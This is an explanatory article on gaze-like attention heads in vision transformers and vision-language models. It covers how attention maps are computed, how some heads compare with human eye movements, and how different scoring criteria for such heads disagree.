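# Gaze-like attention heads in vision transformers: what it means for a head to attend to task-relevant image regions

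## What is an attention head, and what does its map show?

An attention head is a unit inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models and many image models. It lets each element of the input draw on a weighted mix of the other elements. In a vision transformer, which processes images, most of these elements represent small squares of the picture, so a researcher can make an attention map by colouring each square by its weight and laying the result over the photograph. The largest weights often fall on the object that matters, such as a dog on a lawn, and people have long read these maps as a record of where a model looks. *Show, Attend and Tell* (2015), a paper on automatic image captioning that predates the transformer, described a model that learns to "fix its gaze on salient objects" while it produces the matching words.

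A gaze-like head is one whose attention map concentrates on the part of the image needed for a task. The term describes a pattern of attention weights. Because of what a head computes, you can't tell from the pattern alone whether it matters to the model's answer.

### From an image to tokens

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT) in the form that most later work builds on. The model cuts an image of H by W pixels into square patches of P by P pixels, which gives N = HW/P² patches. For example, a 224 by 224 image with 16 by 16 patches gives a 14 by 14 grid, or 196 patches. The model flattens each patch's pixels into a list of numbers and multiplies the list by a learned matrix to produce a vector of fixed length (768 numbers in ViT-Base, the smallest version). It then adds a learned vector for the patch's position,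 because attention has no other access to the layout of the grid. The resulting vector is called a token.

The model puts one more token, the class token, in front of the 196 patch tokens. The class token starts as the same learned vector for every image, not as an encoding of a patch, and incorporates information from the patches as it passes through the network. The classifier takes its final state as input.

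All 197 tokens then pass through 12 layers. Each layer has an attention part with 12 heads and a small feed-forward network, the MLP, which works on every token separately. Only attention moves information from one token to another, and much of the experimental work relies on this. Both parts add their output to the token's existing vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The paper studies language models, but the ViT has the same additive structure. A head's contribution is one term in a long sum that also includes the original patch vector and the outputs of every other head and layer so far.

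### One head, step by step

From each token's current vector the head computes three shorter ones by multiplying it with three learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. The query belongs to the token that reads. The head compares it with the key of every token by a dot product, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. It divides each result by √d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors, and applies the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive shares that sum to 1. The attention weight that token i gives to token j is

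aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

where m runs over all the tokens that i can read. The head then mixes the value vectors in these proportions, and another learned matrix, Wₒ, converts the mix to the length of the residual stream:

outputᵢ = Wₒ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

The layer adds this output to the vector of token i.

For example, a photograph might have only four patches, with sky at the top left, a dog's head at the top right, grass at the bottom left and the dog's body at the bottom right. The vectors have four entries, so √d is 2, and the class token's query is (2, 2, 0, 0).

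| Token read | Key | Dot product | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class token itself | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Sky | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Dog's head | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.38 |
| Grass | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.14 |
| Dog's body | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.38 |

The exponentials sum to 19.50, and each weight is one exponential divided by that sum. The map omits the class token's entry and places the other four weights at their patches' positions in the image: 0.05 and 0.38 in the top row, 0.14 and 0.38 in the bottom row. The two patches weighted 0.38 show the dog and together have 76% of the total weight.

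Roy Gosthipaty and Paul (2022) use the same method on a real model in *Investigating Vision Transformer representations*, a tutorial with code. They take the class token's weights in the last layer, discard the entry for the class token itself, arrange the rest in the patch grid, stretch the grid to the size of the image and overlay it in colour. The resulting map leaves out the values, so it does not support their claim that the weights "determine which part of the image is important". If the first entry of the value vector is 1 for each dog patch, 6 for the grass, and 0 for the sky and the class token, the first entry of the mix is 0.38 + 0.38 + 0.14 × 6 = 1.60. The grass contributes 0.84 of this and the whole dog 0.76, but the map still highlights the dog.

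### Whose gaze?

Every token has a query, so every token has its own map in every head. ViT-Base has 144 heads and 197 tokens, so it produces 28,368 maps for one image. In *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) show each head's weights as a square table, with a row for each token that attends and a column for each token it attends to. They found heads in which each patch attends to itself whatever the image contains, and others that attend only to patches with the target object. A single attention map for a model therefore shows one row from one head in one layer, or an average over rows, heads or layers.

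In an image encoder, the usual choice is the class token's row. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) popularized it in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* with DINO, a ViT trained without labels. The class token's maps in DINO's last layer trace the outlines of objects closely enough to serve as rough segmentations. Other rows can work too. *Teaching Matters* (2022) compared the class token's maps with the average of the patch tokens' maps and found that they covered the salient object about equally well. Some well-known pictures combine many heads. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues reported that their model attends to regions "semantically relevant for classification", they had averaged the weights over all heads and multiplied the results through all layers. Their picture may be a fair summary of the network, but it isn't evidence that any particular head attends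 to those regions.

A vision-language model (VLM) answers questions about images or describes them. It consists of a vision encoder, a connector and a language model, called the language backbone. *Counting Circuits* (2026), a study of how VLMs count objects, describes LLaVA-1.5's encoder as a "visual tokenizer" that turns the image into a sequence of vectors the language model can process alongside the text. In Qwen3-VL, a model family used in many of the newest experiments, the encoder is a ViT. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the connector compresses each 2 by 2 block of encoder features into one image token, so a map over these tokens is coarser than the encoder's grid. The model also adds features from three levels of the encoder directly to the image tokens in the first three layers of the language backbone.

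The map in a VLM usually shows the attention weights that a text token gives to the image tokens. The text token may be, for instance, the last one in the prompt, from which the model produces the first word of its answer. In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) examined such maps in Qwen3-VL-8B, whose backbone has 1,152 heads (36 layers of 32). They showed the model strips of six comic panels, asked about each panel in turn, and ranked the heads by how much of their attention fell on the panel they asked about. The capitalized term "Gaze Heads" refers to the top 100, while a lower-case "gaze-like head" is any head in any model with a similar kind of map.

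Much of the strongest evidence about what gaze-like heads do comes from text tokens in VLMs, and it does not automatically apply to the class token of an image classifier. A text token's query can depend on the question and the words the model has already generated, whereas a class token's query in an ordinary image encoder depends only on the image. Also, by the time a text token attends to the image, the patches have exchanged information through all the encoder's layers, so the image token at a dog's position may also carry information about the lawn or the whole scene. Patch tokens in the late layers of an image classifier have mixed in the same way, but a VLM processes them further in its language backbone.

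A text token divides its weight between image and text, so its weights on the image can sum to far less than 1. Once software rescales both maps to full brightness, the map of a head with 98% of its weight on the text and 2% on the dog will look as sharp as that of a head with 90% on the dog. Gandikota and Bau ranked heads by raw weights for this reason.

### How far the comparison with human gaze holds

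The comparison with gaze is partly apt. The retina resolves fine detail only in its centre, the fovea, so the eyes jump several times a second to point it at different places. Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, treats choosing where to point the fovea as a way of allocating limited resources. People can also attend to a spot without moving their eyes, which psychologists call covert attention. An attention head resembles covert attention more than gaze, since the input stays the same and only its use varies.

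But a person looks in one direction at a time, while a VLM like Qwen3-VL-8B has 1,152 heads, each producing an attention map at every text token. With so many maps, finding one that is concentrated on the dog is not surprising in itself.

The weights also have to sum to 1, so a head can't attend to nothing, as a person can by shutting their eyes. If all keys match the query equally well, the class token in ViT-Base spreads its weight evenly, about 0.005 per token. If one key scores slightly higher for some incidental reason, its token gets more weight. A patch may therefore be bright on the map even when the head has no useful information to retrieve.

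An attention head differs most from human gaze in what happens to the regions outside its focus. The brain receives less detail about anything outside the fovea. In a standard ViT, a patch that one head gives little weight still goes through every layer and every MLP at full precision. Other heads can use it, and so can other patch tokens, which may then pass its content to the class token. A dark area on one head's map is therefore weak evidence that the model did not use that region.

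*Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention* (2023) goes further and rejects the word "attention". It argues that human attention restricts processing to part of the scene under the influence of goals, while a ViT runs once from input to output with no feedback through which goals could act. On this account, the dot product measures how similar two tokens are, so a head merely groups patches that look alike. I think the grouping claim is too general. Queries and keys come from separate learned matrices, so a high score need not mean that the two tokens are similar. Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024) analysed those matrices in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers* and found that the early layers of many ViTs do favour similar tokens, but they also point out that attending to dissimilar tokens can supply context. The feedback argument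 is sound for a single pass through an image encoder but weaker for a VLM, whose input includes the question and each word it has generated. Gandikota and Bau observed the attention of their 100 heads moving from panel to panel as the model described a strip, which at least looks like a shifting focus.

### Three claims in "the head looks at the dog"

Saying that a head attends to a dog can mean that some token places most of its attention weight in that head on the dog's patches. It can also mean that the head moves information about the dog into that token, or that the model's output depends on the head doing so. People switch between these meanings without noticing, but each needs its own evidence.

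For the location of the weight, the map is enough, provided one knows whose row it is and whether anyone has rescaled it.

The map doesn't show what information the head moves. Elhage and colleagues describe the choice of tokens a head reads from as "completely separable" from what it reads there and how it writes the result. For example, in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) showed Qwen3-VL-8B a strip of panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and asked for the letter inside a given shape, such as the star. They then used activation patching, copying in queries, keys or values from a run with a different image and a different question. Copying the queries in just eight heads made the model answer the other question about the current image in 81.0% of cases. Copying the image keys, also in eight heads, made it answer as if the shapes were where they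 had been in the other image in 83.1% of cases. Queries and keys together therefore determined which panel the model picked.

In the heads that match the requested shape to its panel, the researchers replaced the image values with those from the other image, which had different letters in its panels. The answer stayed the same in 95.4% of cases. Their explanation is that these heads fetch the panel's location, which is the same in both images, and that other heads read the letter later. Such a head's weight on the star panel could therefore easily be mistaken for a sign that it is reading the letter.

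Only an intervention can show whether the model's output depends on the head, for example ablating the head (removing its output) and seeing what changes. Another head may supply the same information, or later layers may not use it. Gandikota and Bau describe the match between their heads' attention and the narration as correlational, and only then test what happens when they force the attention elsewhere.

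None of the three claims implies the next, and a later claim can be true even when an earlier one is false. For example, image tokens mix information from different parts of the image, so a head with all its weight on the lawn could be carrying information about the dog.

### Relevant to whom?

The term "task-relevant region" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean the region that is relevant to a person or the patches that the model's output depends on, and these may differ. Researchers usually use the first meaning and identify the region from a human label, a record of human gaze or the wording of the question.

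If nearly every dog in a classifier's training photographs stood on grass, the classifier could learn to use grass as a sign of "dog". A head that attends to the grass would then score poorly against a human outline of the dog, even though the model relied on it, while a head that covers the dog perfectly might contribute nothing. The 2023 paper on perceptual grouping tested several kinds of vision transformer on images in which one item stands out from its neighbours. The attention modules generally gave more weight to the other items or to the background, whereas people would have noticed the odd one out immediately. This test compares the maps with what people notice, so it doesn't show which patches the models need in order to classify an image.

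The two senses are closer in some experiments than in others. A model asked what happens in the fourth panel of a comic strip can hardly answer correctly without using information from that panel. But a model that correctly labels a photograph "dog" may not have used information from the region showing the dog.

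## Do any heads look where people look?

Some heads put their largest attention weight near where people look, at least when people watch films about other people. Most of the evidence comes from image encoders trained without labels, starting with an observation about object outlines.

### Object outlines in DINO

Caron and colleagues trained DINO without labels for what the objects in its photographs were or where they were, yet its last-layer attention maps trace the objects' outlines. DINO uses two copies of a network, a student and a teacher. It cuts several crops from each photograph, gives all of them to the student and only the large ones to the teacher, and trains the student to produce the teacher's output. For example, when the student receives a small crop with a dog's ear, it has to match the teacher's output for a crop that shows most of the picture.

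To measure how well the maps outlined objects, the researchers kept the patches that together held 60% of a map's weight and compared this mask with the object's true outline in a standard set of labelled photographs. They used Jaccard similarity, the area the two masks share divided by the total area they cover. In a small ViT with 16-pixel patches, the best DINO head scored 45.9 out of 100. The same architecture trained with labels scored 27.3, barely above a random baseline of 22.0. If the mask and the object had equal areas, a score of 45.9 would mean that each covered about 63% of the other, so the DINO maps outline objects only roughly.

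However, an attention map that outlines an object differs from human gaze. People looking at a dog fix on a few points, often on its face, rather than looking evenly over its body. Caron and colleagues compared their maps with object masks, not with eye movements.

### Turning a head into a viewer

Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa (2025), in *Emergence of human-like attention and distinct head clusters in self-supervised vision transformers*, compared ViT attention with human eye movements. They trained 36 small ViTs, six for each combination of depth (4, 8 or 12 layers) and training method (DINO or ordinary training with labels). All the models had six heads per layer and were trained on the same 1.28 million images, so differences between them should come from depth and training method.

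The human data came from two earlier collections. In one, 104 people watched a 77-second video made of 12 short film and television clips, all with human characters. They included 27 adults and 25 children with typical development, and the same numbers with autism. In the other, 63 adults each watched about 40 Hollywood clips from a pool of 200, each about 30 seconds long. The pool had 120 clips with human actors, mostly from dramas, 40 from cartoons, and 40 from nature films or documentaries.

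An eye tracker records one point at each moment, while a head produces a whole map. To compare the two, the researchers fed the video to each ViT frame by frame, took the class token's map in each head, blurred it slightly and recorded the position of its peak as the head's "gaze". This discards the rest of the map, so a peak on an actor's face gives the same recorded gaze whether it holds 60% of the head's weight or 2%.

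For every pair of viewers, human or artificial, the researchers then measured the distance between the two gaze points at each moment and took the median over the video. They used multidimensional scaling to turn these medians into positions in an abstract space, where viewers with similar gaze lie close together. They built the space from the people alone and placed the heads in it afterwards. The origin represents the typical human viewer, and a head's distance from the origin shows how unusual its gaze would be for a person.

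### Which heads came close

For the main test, Yamamoto and colleagues took the five heads in each model nearest to the origin. Among the ViTs, only the 12-layer DINO models had distances that did not differ significantly from those of typically developing adults (p = 0.10). Heads from all the other ViTs lay significantly further out, as did GBVS, a classical saliency model that predicts gaze from simple features such as colour, contrast and motion. Label-trained models did worse than DINO models in all nine pairings of depths.

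The test found no clear difference between 30 distances from heads and 27 from adults (p = 0.10), but this does not establish that the two sets are the same. The researchers had also picked these heads after the fact, by the same measure and on the same video. A 12-layer model has 72 heads, and the best five will look more human than a typical head even if nothing in training favours human-like attention.

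This selection can't explain the gap between DINO and label-trained models, because the label-trained models had just as many heads to pick from. It could explain part of the advantage of deeper models, since a 4-layer model has only 24 heads.

The Hollywood clips provide a partial check on whether the same heads stay closest to human gaze from video to video. Across all the heads in a model, distances from human gaze on the first video correlated with distances on the dramas at 0.91 to 0.96, on the cartoons at 0.88 to 0.95, and on the nature films at 0.79 to 0.91. A head's closeness to human gaze is therefore fairly stable between videos, but a correlation over all heads doesn't guarantee that the same five are closest each time.

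A head can also correlate highly with human gaze and still match it less well overall. DINO heads matched adult viewers closely on the dramas, less closely on cartoons and least closely on nature films. GBVS, by contrast, came closer to human gaze on the nature films, so the researchers suggested that gaze depends more on simple visual contrast when no people are in the scene.

In the 12-layer DINO models, most of the heads closest to human gaze were in layers 9 and 10. The median distance from gaze fell from layer 1 to layers 8 and 9, then rose again. Researchers usually display the last layer, but plotting only that layer, as Caron and colleagues did, misses most of the closest heads.

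### Faces, figures and background

Yamamoto and colleagues next asked what kinds of heads these layers contain. They pooled the heads from layers 7 and 8 of the 8-layer DINO models and layers 9 and 10 of the 12-layer ones, 144 heads in all, and sorted them by how similar their attention maps were. The sorting used whole maps and no human gaze data. A vote among 24 statistical criteria favoured three groups:

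- 24 heads (17%) concentrated on faces, usually that of the main character.
- 92 heads (64%) covered whole figures, with sharp edges against the background.
- 28 heads (19%) covered the background.

The paper's abstract rounds these shares to 20%, 60% and 20%. The shares cover heads in the four layers that the researchers chose for their closeness to human gaze, not all heads in the network. The 24 face heads come from twelve models, an average of two per model.

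The face heads' attention was closest to human gaze, but not quite the same. In three clips, the researchers marked the eyes, mouths and other features by hand in every frame and estimated how much of the time each viewer looked at them.

| Median share of viewing time | Face heads | Typical adults | Typical children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 42% | 43% | 26% |
| Mouth | 32% | 12% | 19% |
| Whole face | 92% | 65% | 66% |

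Adults spent about a third of the time looking at something other than a face. The face heads' attention almost never peaked outside a face, and it peaked on the mouth much more often than adults looked there. The heads' percentages measure where the peak was over time, so they don't mean that 92% of a head's attention weight lay on faces.

The table also helps to explain how such heads can resemble adult viewers in the main test. If an adult looks at the main character's face 65% of the time and a head's peak is there 92% of the time, both must be on that face at least 57% of the time. Because the test used the median distance over the video, being on the same face for more than half of it is enough to make the distance small, wherever the adult looks the rest of the time.

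The heads and the adults differed more on a six-second clip of two boys in conversation. The typical adults shifted their gaze from one boy to the other almost in unison, with four clear switches. The peaks of the face heads stayed mostly on the boy on the right, whose face was turned to the camera and looked larger. Yamamoto and colleagues point out that the ViTs received single frames, so they lacked the head and mouth movements that guide human viewers in a conversation. The split of attention between the two boys still changed partly in step in the heads and the adults, with a correlation of 0.425. The researchers take this as a hint that the heads responded to some subtle cue other than face size, which hardly changed during the clip, but a correlation of that size accounts for only about 18% of the variation.

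The heads may match human gaze only because they detect faces, and people watching films tend to look at faces. Several results fit this reading. The match weakened when there were no human actors, and the face heads also favoured animal faces, with a median of 85% in 875 photographs. In a random sample of 1,000 training images, nearly half contained a recognisable human or animal face. Yamamoto and colleagues speculate that this is why DINO learned to detect faces, because a feature present in half of all images is the most informative for telling images apart.

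When a scene contains several faces, though, detecting faces isn't enough to match where adults look. In earlier work, Suda and Kitazawa found that a simulated viewer who picks one of the visible faces at random can produce a gaze path quite unlike that of adults. So the face heads must usually have peaked on the same face that the adults chose.

The experiments compared attention maps with eye movements. They did not remove any head or redirect its attention, so they do not show whether a DINO model's output depends on its face heads.

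### Using human gaze to choose patches

The resemblance looks weaker outside films. *Human Gaze Improves Vision Transformers by Token Masking* (Kockwelp, Beckmann and Risse, 2025) compared human gaze with transformer attention in object classification and found "clear structural differences" on natural images. This doesn't contradict the Osaka study by Yamamoto and colleagues, who searched for the individual heads closest to human gaze and found the best match in scenes with human actors.

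Kockwelp and colleagues also restricted pretrained ViTs to the patches that people had looked at. The models classified robustly with fewer tokens, and in some configurations were more accurate than with the whole image. Choosing patches by the object's outline worked about as well in most settings, so the benefit may come from covering the object rather than from gaze itself.

The region that people look at can therefore hold enough information for a model whose own attention is distributed differently.

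Human gaze can also serve as a training signal. *Fixating on Attention* (2023), a study of driving decisions in virtual reality, added a term to the training objective that rewards overlap between a ViT's attention and human fixations. It reports that using fixations in this and other ways improved performance. The gain suggests that fixations contain useful information about the task, but a model trained to match them is poor evidence that heads do so without that training.

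### Grouping or selection?

A head and a person may arrive at the same spot by different processes. In *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention*, Mehrani and Tsotsos argue that heads group similar patches and do not select any. They tested models on 1,800 artificial images, each with four rows of shapes in which alternate rows differed in one feature, such as hue, size or orientation. In nearly all layers of all models, the attention modules responded differently to the two sets of shapes, as expected from grouping. In a standard ViT, the contrast between the shapes and the background fell steeply in later layers.

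Grouping alone doesn't rule out selection, so Mehrani and Tsotsos added a pop-out test, in which one item differs from the rest. They used 2,514 artificial images, each a 7-by-7 grid of items. A program went to the brightest point of a model's map, covered it, moved to the next brightest, and counted the steps until it reached the odd item. For the standard ViT, the program would find the odd item by chance about 6% of the time within 15 steps and 40% within 100. Most models' attention maps did no better than chance. In 2,001 photographs of similar objects with one exception, the maps nearly always peaked higher on an ordinary object than on the odd one.

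Yamamoto and colleagues also tested pop-out displays, giving the DINO models five artificial images. In four of them, one item differed in colour, size, shape or orientation. In the fifth, a square was visible only by the direction of its hatching. The averaged map of the face heads highlighted the differing region in all five, while GBVS missed the hatched square. The figure heads gave similar results. Yamamoto and colleagues stress that the earlier negative finding came from models trained with labels, and they attribute the difference to DINO.

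Their reply shows that pop-out can occur in a ViT, but it doesn't establish that training is the cause. It uses only five displays, while the earlier study used more than 4,500 images, and the published comparison includes no label-trained ViT. The two teams also measured different things. Mehrani and Tsotsos left out the class token and analysed the output of the whole attention module, the mixed values that the heads write into the patch tokens. Yamamoto and colleagues analysed the class token's attention weights in selected groups of heads from late layers. In a few heads, the class token could attend most strongly to the odd item even if the module's average output doesn't make that item stand out.

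Separating the two explanations would require comparing class-token maps from both DINO and label-trained models on the larger image sets. Training probably matters to some extent. In the 2023 study, only two versions of BEiT favoured the odd object in the photographs, and only in their later layers. BEiT is a ViT whose training begins with predicting hidden parts of an image without labels. Other versions of BEiT, with the same architecture but different training, produced very different maps.

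Grouping and selection may also coexist in one network. Grouping by similarity should produce heads that cover a whole body up to its edges. *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans* (2023) supports this with evidence from patch tokens. In self-supervised ViTs, the patches with the highest affinity to a given patch tend to lie on the same object. Similarity between patches less obviously explains a head that peaks on one face in a scene with several, because the other faces resemble it.

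Yamamoto and colleagues suggest that figure heads supply candidates and face heads pick the central one, but they have no direct evidence for this yet. Heads in the same layer also work in parallel, so a face head could use a figure head's result only if the figure head sat in an earlier layer.

They also dispute the claim that ViTs lack the feedback on which human attention depends. The class token collects information from the patches, and this information shapes its query in the next layer, which they compare to a top-down signal in the brain. This mechanism could explain how the choice of one face depends on the rest of the scene. But it doesn't let goals influence attention, because the class token's query still depends only on the image.

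The Osaka study also included three neural networks trained directly on recordings of where people look. On the videos, these networks fell among the adult viewers in all three genres, including the cartoons and nature films, where the DINO heads diverged from the adults. But they failed to highlight the odd item in the five pop-out displays, possibly because their training data contained no such images. A network that predicts human gaze well in films can therefore miss an odd shape that a person would notice immediately.

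## How is a head scored as attending to the relevant region?

Comparing a head with human viewers requires eye-tracking data. Most researchers instead define the relevant region in advance, using an object's outline or the wording of a question, and calculate a score from the head's attention weights. These scores measure different properties, so a head can rank first on one and near the bottom on another.

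### Weight and overlap

The most direct score is the share of a head's image attention that falls inside the region:

share = (sum of aⱼ over the patches in the region) / (sum of aⱼ over all image patches)

Here aⱼ is the attention weight on patch j. A head that spreads its attention evenly puts 40% of it on a dog that fills 40% of the image, so the region's share of attention is hard to interpret without dividing it by the region's share of the image area. An even spread gives a ratio of 1, and a higher ratio means the head favours the region.

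Another common score is the Jaccard similarity from the DINO experiments, which computer-vision papers usually call intersection over union. For a mask M of the patches above some cutoff and a region R, it is

overlap = |M ∩ R| / |M ∪ R|

The two scores can rank heads in opposite orders. Suppose a dog fills 20 of an image's 100 patches. A diffuse head gives each dog patch a weight of 0.012 and every other patch 0.0095, so the dog gets 0.24, slightly more than the 0.20 it would get from an even spread. A peaked head puts 0.90 on one patch, the dog's eye, and spreads the other 0.10 over the background. Relative to area, the peaked head scores 4.5 and the diffuse head 1.2. But if the mask consists of all patches above the map's mean weight of 0.01, the diffuse head's mask matches the dog exactly and its overlap is 1, while the peaked head's overlap is 0.05. The face heads in the DINO models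 would also have low overlap with an outline of the whole body.

The overlap also depends on the cutoff. For DINO, Caron and colleagues kept the strongest patches until they held 60% of the attention weight. Under that rule, the diffuse head's mask grows to 58 patches and its overlap drops from 1 to 0.34.

### Attention to the image as a whole

In a VLM, a text token can give most of its weight to other text, so some criteria start with how much weight reaches the image at all. Deng and Yang (2025), in *MaskCD*, used this to find what they call Image Heads, as part of a method against hallucinations (descriptions of things that aren't in the picture). They had LLaVA-1.5-7B, a VLM with 1,024 heads in its language backbone, describe 500 photographs. At each generated token they summed every head's weights over the image tokens:

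S = sum of aⱼ over all image tokens

They then counted how often each head's S exceeded a threshold τ and classed any head with a count above zero as an Image Head. A head therefore qualifies even if it exceeds the threshold only once in the captions' roughly 64,000 tokens. At τ = 0.95, 192 heads qualified, and at τ = 0.5, 506 did, about half of the heads in the backbone.

Gandikota and Bau reimplemented the method for Qwen3-VL-8B and describe a different rule in Deng and Yang's released code. The code takes S from a single forward pass and standardises it within the layer:

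z = (S − mean S in the layer) / (standard deviation of S in the layer)

Heads with z above 2.5 count as Image Heads. This rule can disagree with a fixed threshold on S. A head with S = 0.95 passes a threshold of 0.9 in any layer, but its z may be low if the other heads in its layer also attend mostly to the image. A head with S = 0.4 fails that threshold but can have a high z if the others attend almost entirely to text. Both rules count attention to any part of the image equally.

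Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, looked for heads whose attention maps locate the object a phrase describes. Using the attention weights of the last text token, they first kept the heads with a high average S over 1,000 image-phrase pairs. The cutoff, set where the sorted curve of S bends most sharply, was 0.24 for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

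They then measured how scattered each map is. They marked the patches above the map's mean, joined marked patches that touch, even at a corner, into clusters, and calculated the spatial entropy

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the marked patches that lie in cluster i. If 12 marked patches form one cluster, H is 0. With a cluster of 11 and one stray patch, H is 0.29, and with two clusters of six it is 0.69. The total size of the clusters doesn't matter, so a single cluster that covers half the image also has an entropy of 0.

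For each image and phrase, the researchers listed the ten heads with the lowest entropy among those above the cutoff. They ranked heads by how often they made this list and called the top few Localization Heads. Neither the cutoff nor the entropy depends on the object's true position, so the researchers could use that position to check the ranking. The attention of higher-ranked heads tended to overlap better with the object's mask, with rank correlations above 0.7 in every VLM they tested.

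A compact cluster can still be in the wrong place, as one of their comparisons shows. They used the maps of three heads in LLaVA-1.5-13B to draw boxes around objects, and counted a box as correct if it overlapped the true one by at least half.

| How they chose the three heads | Correct boxes |
|---|---|
| Total image attention only, same heads for every image | 23.9% |
| Spatial entropy only, same heads for every image | 31.3% |
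| Both criteria, new heads for each image | 67.4% |
| Both criteria, same heads for every image | 87.2% |

Kang and colleagues explain the gap between the last two rows by noting that the most compact map for one image may centre on something other than the object named in the phrase. A head whose maps are compact across many images is more likely to follow the text.

### Does the attention move with the question?

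A head can have high image attention and low entropy while attending to the same spot every time. The gaze score of Gandikota and Bau exposes this, because it draws on all six of their questions about a comic strip, one for each panel. The weights of the final prompt token give each head a 6 by 6 table, in which Aₖⱼ is the total weight on panel j when the question is about panel k, averaged over 500 strips. The gaze score is the mean of the table's diagonal:

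gaze score = (1/N) Σₖ Aₖₖ

where N is the number of regions. A head that ignores the question has the same row for every k. Its diagonal then contains the N entries of that one row, which sum to at most 1, so its gaze score can't exceed 1/N. For six panels the limit is 0.17. Most of the 1,152 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B score 0.05 or less, but the highest scores are above 0.5, well beyond what a fixed pattern could reach.

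### Three heads, three questions

The criteria are easiest to compare on an image with three equal regions side by side and one question about each region. Three heads respond as follows:

- Head A always puts 0.90 on region 1 and 0.05 on each other region.
- Head B puts 0.60 on the region in question, 0.10 on each other region and 0.20 on text.
- Head C puts 0.03 on the region in question and 0.97 on text.

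For simplicity, each head spreads its weight evenly within a region, and the three heads make up a whole layer.

| Score | Head A | Head B | Head C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on region 1 when the question is about region 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Total image attention, S | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| S standardised within the layer, z | 0.93 | 0.45 | −1.39 |
| Spatial entropy, H | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gaze score | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
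| Gaze score after dividing by S | 0.33 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Share of image attention relative to area (mean) | 1.00 | 2.25 | 3.00 |
| Overlap, with the mean as cutoff (mean) | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Head A ranks first on total image attention and in a test with questions only about region 1. Its gaze score is 1/3, the highest possible for a head whose attention doesn't depend on the question. With a cutoff like 0.24, the Localization criteria would exclude head C for its low image attention. They can't distinguish A from B, because the attention of both always forms one compact cluster.

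Head B has the highest gaze score only when the weights are raw. Dividing them by total image attention gives head C a perfect score, even though it puts 97% of its weight on text. The ratio to area has the same fault. So does overlap, because a faint map and a strong map of the same shape produce the same mask.

The raw gaze score also has a weakness: a head that follows the question, putting 1/3 of its attention on the region the question is about and the rest on text, would tie with head A, which does not follow the question. One way to separate them would be to subtract from each diagonal entry the average of the other entries in its column, which is the weight that region gets when the question is about something else. Head A would then score 0, head B 0.50 and the new head 0.33.

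### Little agreement on a real model

Gandikota and Bau ranked all the heads in Qwen3-VL-8B by the gaze score and by their versions of the other two criteria, and counted how many heads the top sets shared.

| Shared heads | Top 10 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze score and Image Heads | 0 | 43 |
| Gaze score and Localization Heads | 1 | 26 |
| Image Heads and Localization Heads | 0 | 33 |
| All three | 0 | 13 |

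Two random sets of 100 heads would share about nine, so the top-100 sets overlap more than chance would predict. Some of the extra overlap is to be expected, because every criterion favours heads that attend to the image at all. If there were 300 such heads, two random sets of 100 drawn from them would share about 33. Redirecting the three sets changes the model's answers to different degrees, so the choice of criterion also matters in practice.

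Part of the disagreement may come from the reimplementation. Kang and colleagues calculate entropy separately for each image and phrase, whereas Gandikota and Bau first averaged each head's maps over all the questions and strips. In the three-region example, head B's average map has 0.27 on every region, so its cluster disappears, while head A's map stays the same. This averaging penalises heads that follow the question, which the gaze score favours. The original Localization criteria might therefore agree with the gaze score better than the reimplemented ones do.

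### When a paper calls the score "importance"

None of these scores takes the model's output into account, so none can show how much a head matters to it. Lall and Liu (2025), in *Eyes on Target*, nevertheless define "head importance" by attention weights. Their paper adds eye-tracking data to an object detector for first-person video and uses the metric to examine how the heads change. For an image with L patches, the definition amounts to averaging the weights between all pairs of patches,

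importance = (1/L²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ

and then averaging over the images. If each patch's weights over the patches sum to 1, the double sum is L, and the importance is 1/L for every head on every image. The metric would then give all heads the same value, whatever they attend to.

The published values don't fit this formula. Lall and Liu report between 0.41 and 0.68 for three heads, but the formula would give 0.005 for a grid of 196 patches. They may have averaged the scores before the softmax, since their equation for A omits the softmax, although their text includes it. That average wouldn't measure attention either, because adding 5 to every score would raise it by 5 without changing any attention weights.

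Their "gaze-aware" version combines this metric with a second term:

gaze-aware importance = 0.7 × importance + 0.3 × (average weight on the patches where the person looked)

If the weights sum to 1, the other term is the same for every head, so the gaze term alone determines the ranking. The gaze term is a version of the weight-inside-the-region score without the correction for area. It measures only how closely a head's attention matches a person's gaze.

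For the basic metric, Lall and Liu cite Li and colleagues, who use the same symbol for a different quantity:

importance = P(true class) − P(true class with the head removed)

Researchers can measure a head's effect on classification by setting its attention matrix to zero and recording the drop in the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. This requires a second run of the model without the head. Lall and Liu acknowledge that changes in their metric don't directly correlate with better performance.

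### Choices that change a score

Even with a fixed formula, whether a head counts as an Image Head can depend on which generated token's attention weights are scored. Deng and Yang compared captions with yes/no questions, using a little over 12,000 generated tokens for each. At τ = 0.95, they found 178 Image Heads with captions and only 4 with yes/no questions. Within captions, they found more Image Heads with colour words and other attributes than with nouns, and far fewer with words such as "the".

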